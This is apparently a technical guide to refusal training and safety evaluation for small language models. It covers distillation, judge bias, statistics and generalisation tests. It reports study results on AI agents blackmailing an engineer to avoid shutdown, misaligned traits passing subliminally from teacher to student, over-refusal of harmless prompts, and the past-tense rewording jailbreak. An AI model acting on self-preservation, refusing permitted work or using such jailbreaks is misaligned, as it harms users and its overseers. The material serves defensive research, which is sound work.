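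Self-generated data fits the student more closely than STAR-1 does, with a perplexity of 1.55 against 7.35 on Qwen3-1.7B, but the closer fit probably isn't what made the models safer. Lee and colleagues also had the student respond without the instruction to refuse, and kept only prompts for which all five sampled responses were safe. On Qwen3-8B, the average of the harm and false refusal rates then rose from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas with the instruction it fell to 4.5%. The strict filter is partly responsible. A prompt that the student handles safely half the time has only a 3% chance of passing, so the data contained mostly prompts the student already handled safely.

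Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, two students of similar size, each wrote refusals under the same instruction and then trained on the other's. The combined rate for R1-Distill fell by 14.3 points with Qwen's data and by 8.0 points with its own, so the less familiar text made it safer. But reasoning got worse in both students when they trained on each other's refusals, by as much as 22.6 points for Qwen. In these experiments, familiar text seems to protect a model's general abilities more than it improves refusals.

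*STAR-1* also performed far better in its original tests than in those by Lee and colleagues, who trained only small LoRA matrices. With that method, 1,000 examples may not have been enough to change the model much. *STAR-S* (2026) tests teachers more fairly by having three strong models respond under the same safety rules as the student. Students trained on the teachers' responses were about as safe as the one trained on its own, or slightly less safe.

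Training on self-generated refusals can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues tested for this with WildBenign, a set of harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, where refusals rose from 0.2% to 24.4% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 0.5% to 14.9% for Qwen3-8B. The XSTest results in both papers do not appear to show this problem.

A further step is to train the student on the responses it writes during training, including harmful ones. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) make the teacher by copying the student and adding a refusal direction to the copy's internal activations, as in the experiments on base models described earlier. This teacher refuses everything. The researchers find the 50 tokens whose probabilities the added direction raises most consistently. The student then writes eight responses to each of 100 harmful prompts, and training moves its probabilities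 for those 50 tokens towards the teacher's at every position.

No one writes a target response in this method. The table gives averages over seven sets of harmful prompts and five tests of general ability.

| Model | Attack success | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

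The method preserves general ability well, but the Llama models hardly improved, and all four were fairly safe to begin with. None of the twelve tests measures refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which is a serious omission when the teacher refuses everything.

These methods all assume that the student can already recognise harm, but Lee and colleagues warn that a base model without safety training may not be able to. A student also won't learn on its own that khat farming is legal in Ethiopia. The developer still has to supply its policy through an approved refusal or an instruction.

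### Habits that come with the teacher

A student model can learn more from its teacher than the intended behaviour, and deleting the obvious examples of unwanted behaviour may not prevent this. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) is an informal report on experiments with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers took the base version of Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model. They trained the base model once on the original responses to those prompts and once on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

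When trained on the Gemini responses, the student often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes chose blackmail in a contrived test scenario. It largely did neither when trained on the Olmo responses to the same prompts, so the difference came from the responses.

The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had a response that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with Olmo's removed the student's confusion about dates, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role play. Apparently the remaining Gemini responses were enough to teach the student the habit, whereas the Olmo replacements taught it a different behaviour.

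Refusals can have such side effects too. In another run, the researchers used Gemini's responses for 89 prompts, drawn from a safety dataset, that one of the two models had refused, and Olmo's responses for the rest. Blackmail increased, although those 89 prompts made up less than 1% of the data. The student was not a small model, and the researchers did not measure false refusals. Even so, if a teacher handles questions about khat farming badly, a developer should probably replace those responses with good ones instead of just deleting them.

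A student model can also pick up traits from a teacher model's text that seems unrelated to them. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, reporting that student models picked up their teachers' preferences or misaligned behaviour from number sequences and code, even after strict filtering.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's loss of safety passes to its student this way. They weakened refusal in two 7-billion-parameter chat models by steering their activations, had them answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained fresh copies of the same models on the answers. With the strongest steering, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe responses to 92% of 100 harmful prompts. Its student did so for 60%, compared with 6% for a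 student of the normal teacher. For Llama 2, the rates were 97% for the steered teacher, 33% for its student, and 2% for a student of the normal teacher.

To compare the models, they divided the student's increase by the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{60 - 6}{92 - 4} \approx 0.61$$

The 4 in the denominator is the normal Qwen teacher's rate. The figure for Llama 2 is 0.32. Milder damage also affected Llama 2 less than Qwen. With Llama 2, a teacher that failed on 45% of the prompts produced a student that failed on only 5%, while a Qwen teacher that failed on 23% produced a student that failed on 12%.

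Part of this transfer may be visible in the training data, since a teacher with weakened refusals might also write fewer warnings in ordinary answers. The researchers didn't steer in random directions as a control, which would have shown whether any disturbance has the same effect. They also limit their conclusions to teachers and students from the same family, because earlier work suggests that subliminal learning may fail between different base models. A small Llama model trained on refusals from Claude or GPT therefore probably faces less risk than one trained on refusals from a larger Llama model or from an altered copy of itself published online.

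This evidence does not confirm the suggestion by Zhang, Liu and colleagues that o1-mini's weaknesses grew in its student models. Gemma, which comes from a different model family, gave unsafe responses at seven times o1-mini's rate. Copying alone would not produce that increase, and forgetting is a simpler explanation.

### Checks before a full run

A developer can look for most of these problems within a day or two, and a good place to start is the student's loss on each source. The developer can take about 200 requests that have both a hand-curated and a model-written refusal, run the untrained student over both versions in its deployment format, and record the average loss per token. The refusal statement and the rationale should be measured separately, since a long rationale full of predictable words can lower the average and hide an odd opening.

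A high loss isn't a reason to reject a source. Developers can read the responses with the highest loss to find which tokens are responsible. If those tokens express the decision to refuse or a local rule, the student needs to learn them. If they are only one author's turns of phrase, developers can have the student reword the response and then check the result against the policy.

The next step is to count the boundary responses in 200 randomly chosen pairs, labelling them as in the audit of model-written refusals. If the true share is a third, the sample's share will usually be within about 7 percentage points of it. The most important count is of boundary responses to prompts that require a refusal, and these responses need rewriting. Where the policy allows an answer, the response can stay, and the prompt belongs with the harmless examples.

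Finally, developers can run a small pilot and compare the results with the untrained model. About 250 refusals should be enough to show a benefit, as they were in Pham and colleagues' experiment. The pilot should include one version trained on each source of refusals, with the same harmless examples in each, and another trained on an equal amount of harmless data only. Developers should repeat each run at least three times with different random seeds. Llama's four runs with o1-mini's responses ranged from 11.7% to 13.9%, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

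The developer should test every version on harmful prompts, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and ordinary tasks, in all the languages the app supports. If attacks succeed more often than they do on the untrained model, more of the same data is unlikely to help. Forgetting can build up over thousands of examples and damage the model even after a good pilot, so the developer should also save and test copies of the model during the full run.

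## Measuring the block rate

After a pilot or a full run, the developer needs to know how many harmful requests each trained model blocks. Using a different labelling tool or training seed can change this count more than switching from one good set of refusals to another.

### The scoring procedure

The first step is to choose the decoding settings, which control how a model turns its probabilities into text. The most important is the temperature. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. Every model compared should use the same temperature, system prompt and maximum response length, preferably those of the finished app. A low maximum length can hide failures by cutting off a response before the harmful part begins.

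Each model then responds to the harmful test prompts and to harmless ones that sound dangerous. The developer should keep the full responses so that someone can relabel them later.

Labelling needs a written rule for what counts as a refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) counts a response as fulfilling a request if it contains substantial content that directly helps, even after an apology or a warning. Everything else counts as a refusal, including a response that begins with "Sure" and then offers nothing useful. Partial help is the hardest case to label. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an annotation study of 500 response pairs in which agreement was 97% on refusals but only 49% on partial refusals. The developer should decide how to count partial refusals before seeing any results.

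If a program does the labelling, a person should check a sample. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a good way to do this. One author labelled 100 responses without seeing the model's name or the automatic label. The sample favoured responses that were easy to mislabel, such as long refusals and refusals without the usual keywords. Two LLM judges had agreed with each other on 89 responses, and the author agreed with them on 81 of those. In seven of the other eight, the judges reported a refusal where the author saw compliance, so their errors mostly made the tested models look safer.

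The checked sample must not include any examples from the judge's instructions. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) kept the 25 examples in its judge's prompt separate from the 100 responses it used to check the judge. With only 100 test prompts, a person can read all of a model's responses in about two hours, at the 73 seconds per response that the *FalseReject* annotators needed.

The last step is to report the results for harmful and harmless prompts together. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics and tested it on 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts. Refusals fell from 95.5% to 81.0% on harmful prompts and from 19.8% to 7.3% on harmless ones, so the gap between the two rates shrank only from 75.7 to 73.7 points. The model mostly refused less often overall and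 became only slightly worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which the rate for harmful prompts alone would not show. The gap can't replace the two rates, though, because one more harmful answer may matter far more than one more false refusal.

### Keyword matching, safety classifiers and LLM judges

Researchers label responses with keyword matching, which searches for set phrases such as "I cannot"; a safety classifier such as Llama Guard; or an LLM judge, usually a general language model that follows written labelling instructions. The table shows how each method would probably label four invented responses to the farming app's question about smuggling khat.

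| Response | Correct label | Keyword matching | Safety classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with smuggling khat." | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| "Smuggling khat is illegal in many countries, and people who try it can go to prison." | Blocked | Not blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", followed by working instructions | Not blocked | Blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked, unless the apology misleads it |
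| "Khat the the border leaf leaf of" | Blocked, but incoherent | Not blocked | Unpredictable | Depends on its instructions |

Keyword matching gets three of the four wrong. It does better when most refusals use stock phrases. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that keyword matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of responses to XSTest prompts, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a classifier that can detect refusals. Both figures exclude responses on which the human annotators disagreed.

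*SORRY-Bench* compares all three methods on 4,400 human-labelled responses. Half were replies to prompts that the researchers had reworded, translated or encoded. The table shows each method's agreement with the human labels (Cohen's kappa) and approximately how long it took to label one model's responses to the benchmark.

| Method | Kappa | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.37 | about 0 s |
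| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 0.39 | 13 s |
| WildGuard | 0.61 | 13 s |
| Mistral-7B as judge | 0.54 | 18 s |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.79 | 260 s |
| Mistral-7B fine-tuned as a judge | 0.81 | 11 s |

These models are from 2024, and current frontier models are probably better judges than GPT-4o was. The fine-tuned Mistral result still shows that about 2,600 human labels can turn a small open model into a good judge. A developer can also keep using the same copy, whereas a provider may update a hosted model between two tests. An ordinary small chat model is a riskier choice. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B to reason before judging, its kappa fell to −0.51, worse than chance, because its own safeguards often made it refuse to give a label.

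Llama Guard probably scores low because it labels harmful content, while the benchmark's labels record whether the response fulfils the request, which a response can do without being harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) used both Llama Guard 3 and the fine-tuned Mistral judge on models trained on general instructions. The share of responses that complied was usually higher than the share that Llama Guard labelled harmful. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, compliance rose during training while measured harm fell, so a developer who reported only one measure would miss the opposite trend in the other.

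### How the labels can favour one source

Heimann and Jacob avoided keyword matching because it undercounts fine-tuned models' refusals by an amount that depends on each model's style. They give no figures for this, but a hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose two small models each block 90 of 100 harmful prompts. One learned from a frontier model's refusals, and 90% of its refusals contain a phrase on the keyword list. The other learned from people who often declined by explaining the law, and only 60% of its refusals contain one. Keyword matching then gives block rates of 81% and 54%, a gap of 27 points between models that block equally often.

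The error also affects the results on harmless prompts, because the second model's false refusals are harder to detect too. That model would therefore appear both less safe and less cautious than it is. If the people had used the stock phrases and the frontier model had not, the bias would be reversed.

An LLM judge can make a different mistake about apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 models pairs of responses that were identical except that one began with an apology, and asked which was safer. The right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version so often that its wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83. Command R favoured the version without the apology by 49 points, while Command R Plus was almost unaffected. (Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Command models.)

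The effect was smaller in a more realistic test. The researchers compared responses from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's responses, which changed its win rate by up to 15 points. These judges compared two responses, and judges that label a single response may behave differently. Still, if a small model learns to apologize and then answer anyway, a judge may give it credit for the apology.

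Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking the judge narrower questions. For the khat prompt, that could mean asking whether the response describes a way to get khat past customs, instead of whether the response is safe. They also tried a jury of three judges from different model families, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. The jury was more reliable than most single judges, but apologies still influenced its verdicts.

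### When one model family writes and judges

A frontier model that writes both the training refusals and the reference answers gives the small model an advantage in wording, as described earlier. If it also judges the small model's answers, it may give higher scores to answers in a style close to its own. If it wrongly treats khat farming as a drug problem, it may teach the small model to refuse questions about the crop and then mark those refusals as correct. The score would then measure agreement with the frontier model instead of compliance with the developer's policy.

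Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favours models trained on related data. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 general prompts. The researchers trained copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the original three models judge the copies against each other.

Let $W_{A,B}$ be the win rate that judge $B$ gives to the student of teacher $A$. The bias score for teachers $A$ and $B$ is

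$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{A,A}-m_A}{m_A}+\frac{W_{B,B}-m_B}{m_B}\right), \qquad m_A=\frac{W_{A,A}+W_{A,B}}{2}$$

and $m_B$ is the same average for the other student. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. A score of zero means that, on balance, the judges don't favour their own students.

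For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. It fell as the judge became less closely related to the teacher:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series of models | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias did not appear in every pair. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the teachers, the Mistral students scored −0.1%. But two other findings are worrying for refusal training in small models. The smallest students had the highest scores, perhaps because they mainly learn repeated surface features such as format. Supervised fine-tuning also produced more bias than direct preference optimization (23.6% against 5.2%).

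The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, so telling a judge to be impartial may not help. Li and colleagues tested remedies on human-labelled comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. They measured how much more often its mistakes favoured its own students than the other models. This error bias was 17.8 without a remedy, 18.3 with a warning in the prompt, 18.7 with paraphrased responses and 15.6 when the judge reasoned step by step. Contextual calibration, which adjusts the judge's scores using a separate set of examples, reduced it to 7.3. In another experiment, targeted rewriting to remove the student's style cut the bias score for one pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Rewriting may therefore help in some cases, but it could also change whether a response counts as a refusal.

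All these figures are for general answers. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, so it may be smaller when a judge only has to decide whether a response contains smuggling instructions, and larger when the response is borderline.

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that wrote none of the training refusals. Heimann and Jacob used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge a Qwen model, but a judge from outside the student's family can still belong to the teacher's family, which matters more here. A label and a written policy are enough to measure a block rate without reference answers. People should also label a sample from each student separately, because a judge can be right 90% of the time overall and still make most of its mistakes on one student.

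### Variation between responses and training runs

A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. An LLM judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. At temperature 0, the figure was still 5% to 12%, because of small differences in how graphics processors round numbers and because the judge was inconsistent.

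Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the block rate varies less than the individual labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the label based on many samples for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Variation in the judge also affects totals less than individual verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that repeating a test changed up to 5.7% of the verdicts but changed the overall win rates by less than one point.

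Training adds a larger source of variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions and repeated each run with five random seeds. They then tested 150 checkpoints (saved copies) on the 440 basic SORRY-Bench prompts. In the most extreme case, two Llama models trained for four epochs with the same data and settings but different seeds fulfilled 73% and 82% of the harmful requests. A developer comparing a model trained on human refusals with one trained on model-written refusals could easily mistake such a nine-point difference for an effect of the refusals' source.

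Fraser and colleagues used no refusal data, and refusal training might give more consistent results than theirs. The repeated pilot runs will show whether it does, and the developer should report every result along with the average.

### Incoherent responses and capability checks

Gibberish can pass as safe, as TinyLlama's did, and it counts as a refusal under the *SORRY-Bench* rule. When the researchers encoded the harmful prompts in ciphers or Morse code, an ordinary Mistral-7B chat model fulfilled 2% or less of them, down from 67%. Most models couldn't read the encoded requests. Larsen measured his lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at the highest temperature, and he suggests that less coherent text may be the reason.

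Incoherence can also make a model look more dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Afterwards, the model often replied to harmful requests with a single character, and Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe. For the most accurate version, the measured harm rate was 48.7%, up from 27.0% before training. The researchers conclude that Llama Guard misclassified a loss of capability as a loss of safety.

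The same model's accuracy on the science questions rose from 78.2% to 86.9%, so someone who used only a multiple-choice test would have concluded that training had improved it. A capability check should therefore include questions that need a written answer. For the farming app, someone could read the model's answers to 50 ordinary questions about crops, prices and permits, and compare them with the answers it gave before fine-tuning.

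Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the responses to the safety prompts too. They calculated it with GPT-2, an older language model, and high values indicated incoherent text. Repetitive text can have low perplexity, so the developer still needs to read a sample of the responses. The developer should report incoherent responses in a separate column and give the block rate both with and without them.

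### How much 100 prompts can show

Suppose one model blocks 94 of 100 harmful prompts and another blocks 88. A confidence interval shows which underlying block rates are plausible, given that another 100 prompts of the same kind would produce a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval works well for rates near 100%. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

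with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. This gives about 88% to 97% for the first model and 80% to 93% for the second.

The intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the models differ, because both models answered the same prompts. A paired test uses this information. Suppose both models block 85 prompts, only the first blocks 9, only the second blocks 3, and neither blocks the remaining 3. The exact McNemar test looks only at the 12 prompts on which the models differ. If the models were equally safe, each of these would be as likely to favour one model as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 is

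$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{12}{0}+\binom{12}{1}+\binom{12}{2}+\binom{12}{3}}{2^{12}} = \frac{598}{4096}\approx 0.15$$

A difference of this size would therefore be unsurprising between equally safe models. The value of $p$ depends on which prompts each model blocked as well as on the totals. If the first model had blocked everything the second did plus six more prompts, the totals would still be 94 and 88, but $p$ would be about 0.03. Using more prompts also makes a real difference easier to detect. With 200 prompts and a split of 18 to 6, $p$ is about 0.02. Asking each of the 100 prompts twice isn't equivalent to using 200 prompts, because two responses to the same prompt tend to be alike.

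A model that blocks all 50 test prompts could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%. With a true failure rate $f$, a model blocks 50 prompts in a row with probability $(1-f)^{50}$, which is still 5% when $f$ is 5.8%. To lower this upper limit to 1%, the model would have to block all of about 300 prompts.

These calculations compare two particular trained models. To find out whether one training method is better than another, the developer has to compare several runs of each. Heimann and Jacob compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own version, which gives more weight to the final answers in the training data. They ran both methods with five seeds, using the same examples for both within each seed. Their version kept the refusal rate on harmful prompts higher in all five pairs, by 4.8 points on average. A t-test on the five differences gave $p \approx 0.036$. The same test can compare two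 sources of refusals, using the difference in block rate for each seed.

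## What a test on the same kind of prompts cannot show

The confidence intervals above cover only sampling error among prompts of the same kind, and many projects never test any other kind. A developer often collects or generates one pool of prompts, sets aside a random part for testing and trains on the rest. In this same-distribution test, the model hasn't trained on the test prompts themselves, but it has trained on others with the same templates, topics and authors.

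### One pool, split two ways

Suppose the farming app's developer writes 20 templates, such as "How to smuggle [product] across borders?", and fills each in 25 ways. The developer sets aside 100 of the resulting 500 prompts for testing.

A random split draws the 100 test prompts from the whole pool of 500. Each test prompt shares its template with 24 others, and on average about 19 of those (24 × 400/499) end up in the training set. The chance that any template is missing from the training set is practically zero. A split by template sets aside four whole templates, which also gives 100 test prompts, and trains on the other 16.

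Suppose the model blocks 97 of the 100 prompts in the random split. In the template split, it blocks 25, 25, 22 and 8 of the 25 prompts from each of the four templates, or 80% overall. The 97% estimates the block rate on new fillings of the 20 known templates. The 80% estimates the rate on new templates by the same author about the same topics. Neither figure estimates how the model handles requests that farmers phrase themselves.

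The 80% is also much less precise than a score on 100 unrelated prompts. If we treat the four template rates as four observations, the 95% interval is 80% plus or minus about 52 points. A better plan is to repeat the split five times, setting aside a different four templates and training a new model each time. This tests every template once, and LoRA makes the repeated training practical.

A single template split can also leave whole subjects out of the test set. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of form documents, put 11 of its 70 templates in the test set. None of the 11 came from two subject areas that made up 43% of the training templates.

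Even different templates can derive from the same original prompt. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used a mathematics benchmark whose easier and harder templates come from the same 100 questions. Its first analysis split the templates separately at each level of difficulty, and most of the original questions on one side of the split also appeared on the other. The developer should therefore record the seed prompt behind each template and keep everything derived from that prompt on one side of the split.

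*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measured the effect of such leaks on a simpler task, sorting purchase records by their text. For word-based classifiers, a random split overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points compared with a split that kept identical items on the same side. On one set of records, a small fine-tuned language model correctly labelled 54.0% of the items whose text was in the training data and 29.6% of the others. The effect on refusals could be quite different in size.

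### Seven tests, from easy to hard

The table lists tests with prompts increasingly different from the training prompts, with examples for the farming app. The last test measures how often the model answers harmless requests helpfully, and the others measure the block rate.

| Test | Example | What a drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New fillings | The smuggling template with ivory instead of khat | The model has learned particular words from the training prompts |
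| New templates | A request for help getting khat past customs, worded as a plea from a relative | It relies on familiar sentence patterns |
| New harm categories | A request for help selling fake seed | Its refusals are tied to the topics in the training data |
| Another author or generator | Prompts from a tester who hasn't seen the training data | It has learned one author's habits, or the new author has a different idea of harm |
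| New languages | The smuggling question in Amharic | Refusal hasn't carried over to the language, or the model understands it poorly |
| Disguised requests | The smuggling question inside a role play | It reacts to open signs of harm and misses the purpose |
| Harmless look-alikes | "Which permits do I need to take khat across the border?" | It refuses because of the wording |

A model can also score lower on a second test simply because that test is harder, so the untrained model should be tested on both. Suppose training raises the block rate from 50% to 95% on the original kind of prompt and from 30% to 60% on another author's prompts. The trained model's scores differ by 35 points, but the untrained model's scores already differed by 20. Training raised the block rate by 45 points on the first test and 30 on the second.

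In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 public datasets to train and test simple classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. Fomin scored them by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt ranks above a random harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the whole test dataset was left out of training. Across the four models tested, this drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

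One possible reason for the gap is that the source of a prompt reveals its label. Another classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time, and most of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts fully explain the gap, because removing the 14 identified shortcut features barely changed the score. A developer can still reduce the risk by having every author write both harmful and harmless prompts.

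The classifiers did even worse when a whole category was missing from their training data. They caught 71.1% of the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn, but only 44.6% when both were left out. A refusal set that covers smuggling and fraud may likewise do little to teach a model to refuse requests about poisoning a neighbour's well.

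Results on another author's test are hard to interpret because different authors' tests differ in several ways at once. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared five safety benchmarks and found that their prompts differed in length and in the harms they emphasised, with one benchmark concentrating on privacy and another on self-harm. A model's compliance rate can also differ widely between two public tests of harmful requests. Kim and Kim's Llama model complied with 2% of AdvBench requests and 25% of HarmBench requests.

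The same problem affects a result in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten models that screen prompts. The best one overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of public benchmark prompts but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data. But many of the new prompts were disguised as business or research requests, so they may have been harder. Testing for memorisation would require new prompts that match the public ones in topic, style and difficulty.

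A small model may fail in a new language because it can't understand the request, so a speaker of the language should read a sample of the answers before the developer adds more refusal examples.

The test on harmless look-alikes exposes models that refuse everything. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a fine-tuned model replied to all 200 harmless test instructions with the exact refusal in its training data.

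### Classifiers that led at home and trailed elsewhere

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (October 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for prompt-safety classifiers in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. These models label prompts as safe or unsafe but do not answer them, so the results are about recognising harm and bear only indirectly on refusal.

The researchers trained two models with 400 million parameters on 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset with human labels. One was a decoder, which generates text, and the other was an encoder, which only reads it. For comparison, they gave the same task to Ministral 3 8B, a general chat model, with instructions but no further training.

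The table shows results for classifiers that output only a label. The first three columns give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentages of safe and of unsafe prompts labelled correctly. Guessing would score 50%. ToxicChat contains real user messages, and the OR-Bench prompts used here sound dangerous but are harmless.

| Model | Aegis 2.0 (same distribution) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, wrongly flagged |
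|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, LoRA | 78.0% | 54.5% | 75.4% | 61.7% |
| Decoder, full fine-tuning | 80.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53.3% |
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B, instructions only | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% |

Across all versions, the trained classifiers scored 1 to 8 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter model on Aegis 2.0 and 8 to 23 points lower on WildJailbreak. Results on ToxicChat were mixed. The classifiers also flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. A less strict threshold wouldn't fix this, because the label-only classifiers were also worse than the larger model at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones.

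By contrast, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by only 2 to 3 points on Aegis 2.0, and on the encoder this difference disappeared once the researchers tuned both learning rates. The choice between the two methods matters much less here than the choice of test.

Full fine-tuning still helped on WildJailbreak, raising the encoder's score by 19 points from 50.6%, compared with 33 points from 51.5% on Aegis 2.0. The experiment also doesn't show that training itself causes the deficit, because Ministral is about twenty times larger, comes from another model family and may have been trained on the public test sets. A fairer test would be to fine-tune Ministral on Aegis 2.0 and check whether it gets worse on WildJailbreak.

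A same-distribution test can also understate an improvement. When Alderete and colleagues trained the LoRA decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its label, accuracy on the same-distribution test, Aegis 2.0, rose by 4 points, from 78.7% to 82.7%. Accuracy on WildJailbreak rose by 13 points, and false flags on OR-Bench fell from 66.0% to 29.1%.

### Training on cases like the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far a correction generalizes when the training cases resemble the test. For the test, they put Anthropic's models in fictional situations where an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

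Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about the ethics of the situation reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers call this approach risky because it makes problems harder to detect without removing much of the underlying fault.

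A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, worked better. With 3 million tokens, it matched the test result that the larger set of test-like scenarios achieved with 85 million, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. The unfamiliar prompts don't explain all of the improvement, since a model had rewritten each response to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

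These were large models making choices as agents, so the percentages don't transfer to refusals in a small model, but the same problem of interpretation applies. If a developer sees that the app fails on smuggling questions framed as homework and adds 50 such questions with refusals, a better score on questions framed as homework shows that the patch worked, but it is little evidence about questions framed as fiction. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak, as long as nobody treats the result on the patched test as evidence of general safety.

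A model's earlier training also affects how it generalises. In another experiment from May 2026, Anthropic trained two models on documents that described different intended values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models generalised to different values. Two small models could therefore train on the same refusals and still behave differently on unfamiliar requests, so the developer should repeat the outside tests whenever the base model changes.

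### Requests in the past tense

Even a simple test on a different kind of prompt can expose a gap in refusal training. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports that many models refused a harmful request but answered when asked how people did the same thing in the past. Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B answered none of 100 harmful requests when asked directly, but answered 27 and 74 of them, respectively, when the requests were put in the past tense.

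Those figures count a request as answered if any of 20 rewordings succeeded, so they exaggerate the difference from a single direct request. But one rewording was often enough. GPT-4o, a frontier model at the time, answered 1% of direct requests and 57% of requests reworded once. The researchers note that refusals tend to carry over to other languages, which makes their failure when the tense changes more surprising. The models tested are now old, but *PAST2HARM* (2026) has since extended the idea to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

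Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to close the gap by rewording 50 of the harmful requests in the past tense, pairing each with a short refusal, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs mixed with ordinary conversations. The table shows attack success on the other 50 requests, again with 20 attempts each, and refusals of 100 harmless requests on similar topics. The first row shows the model before fine-tuning.

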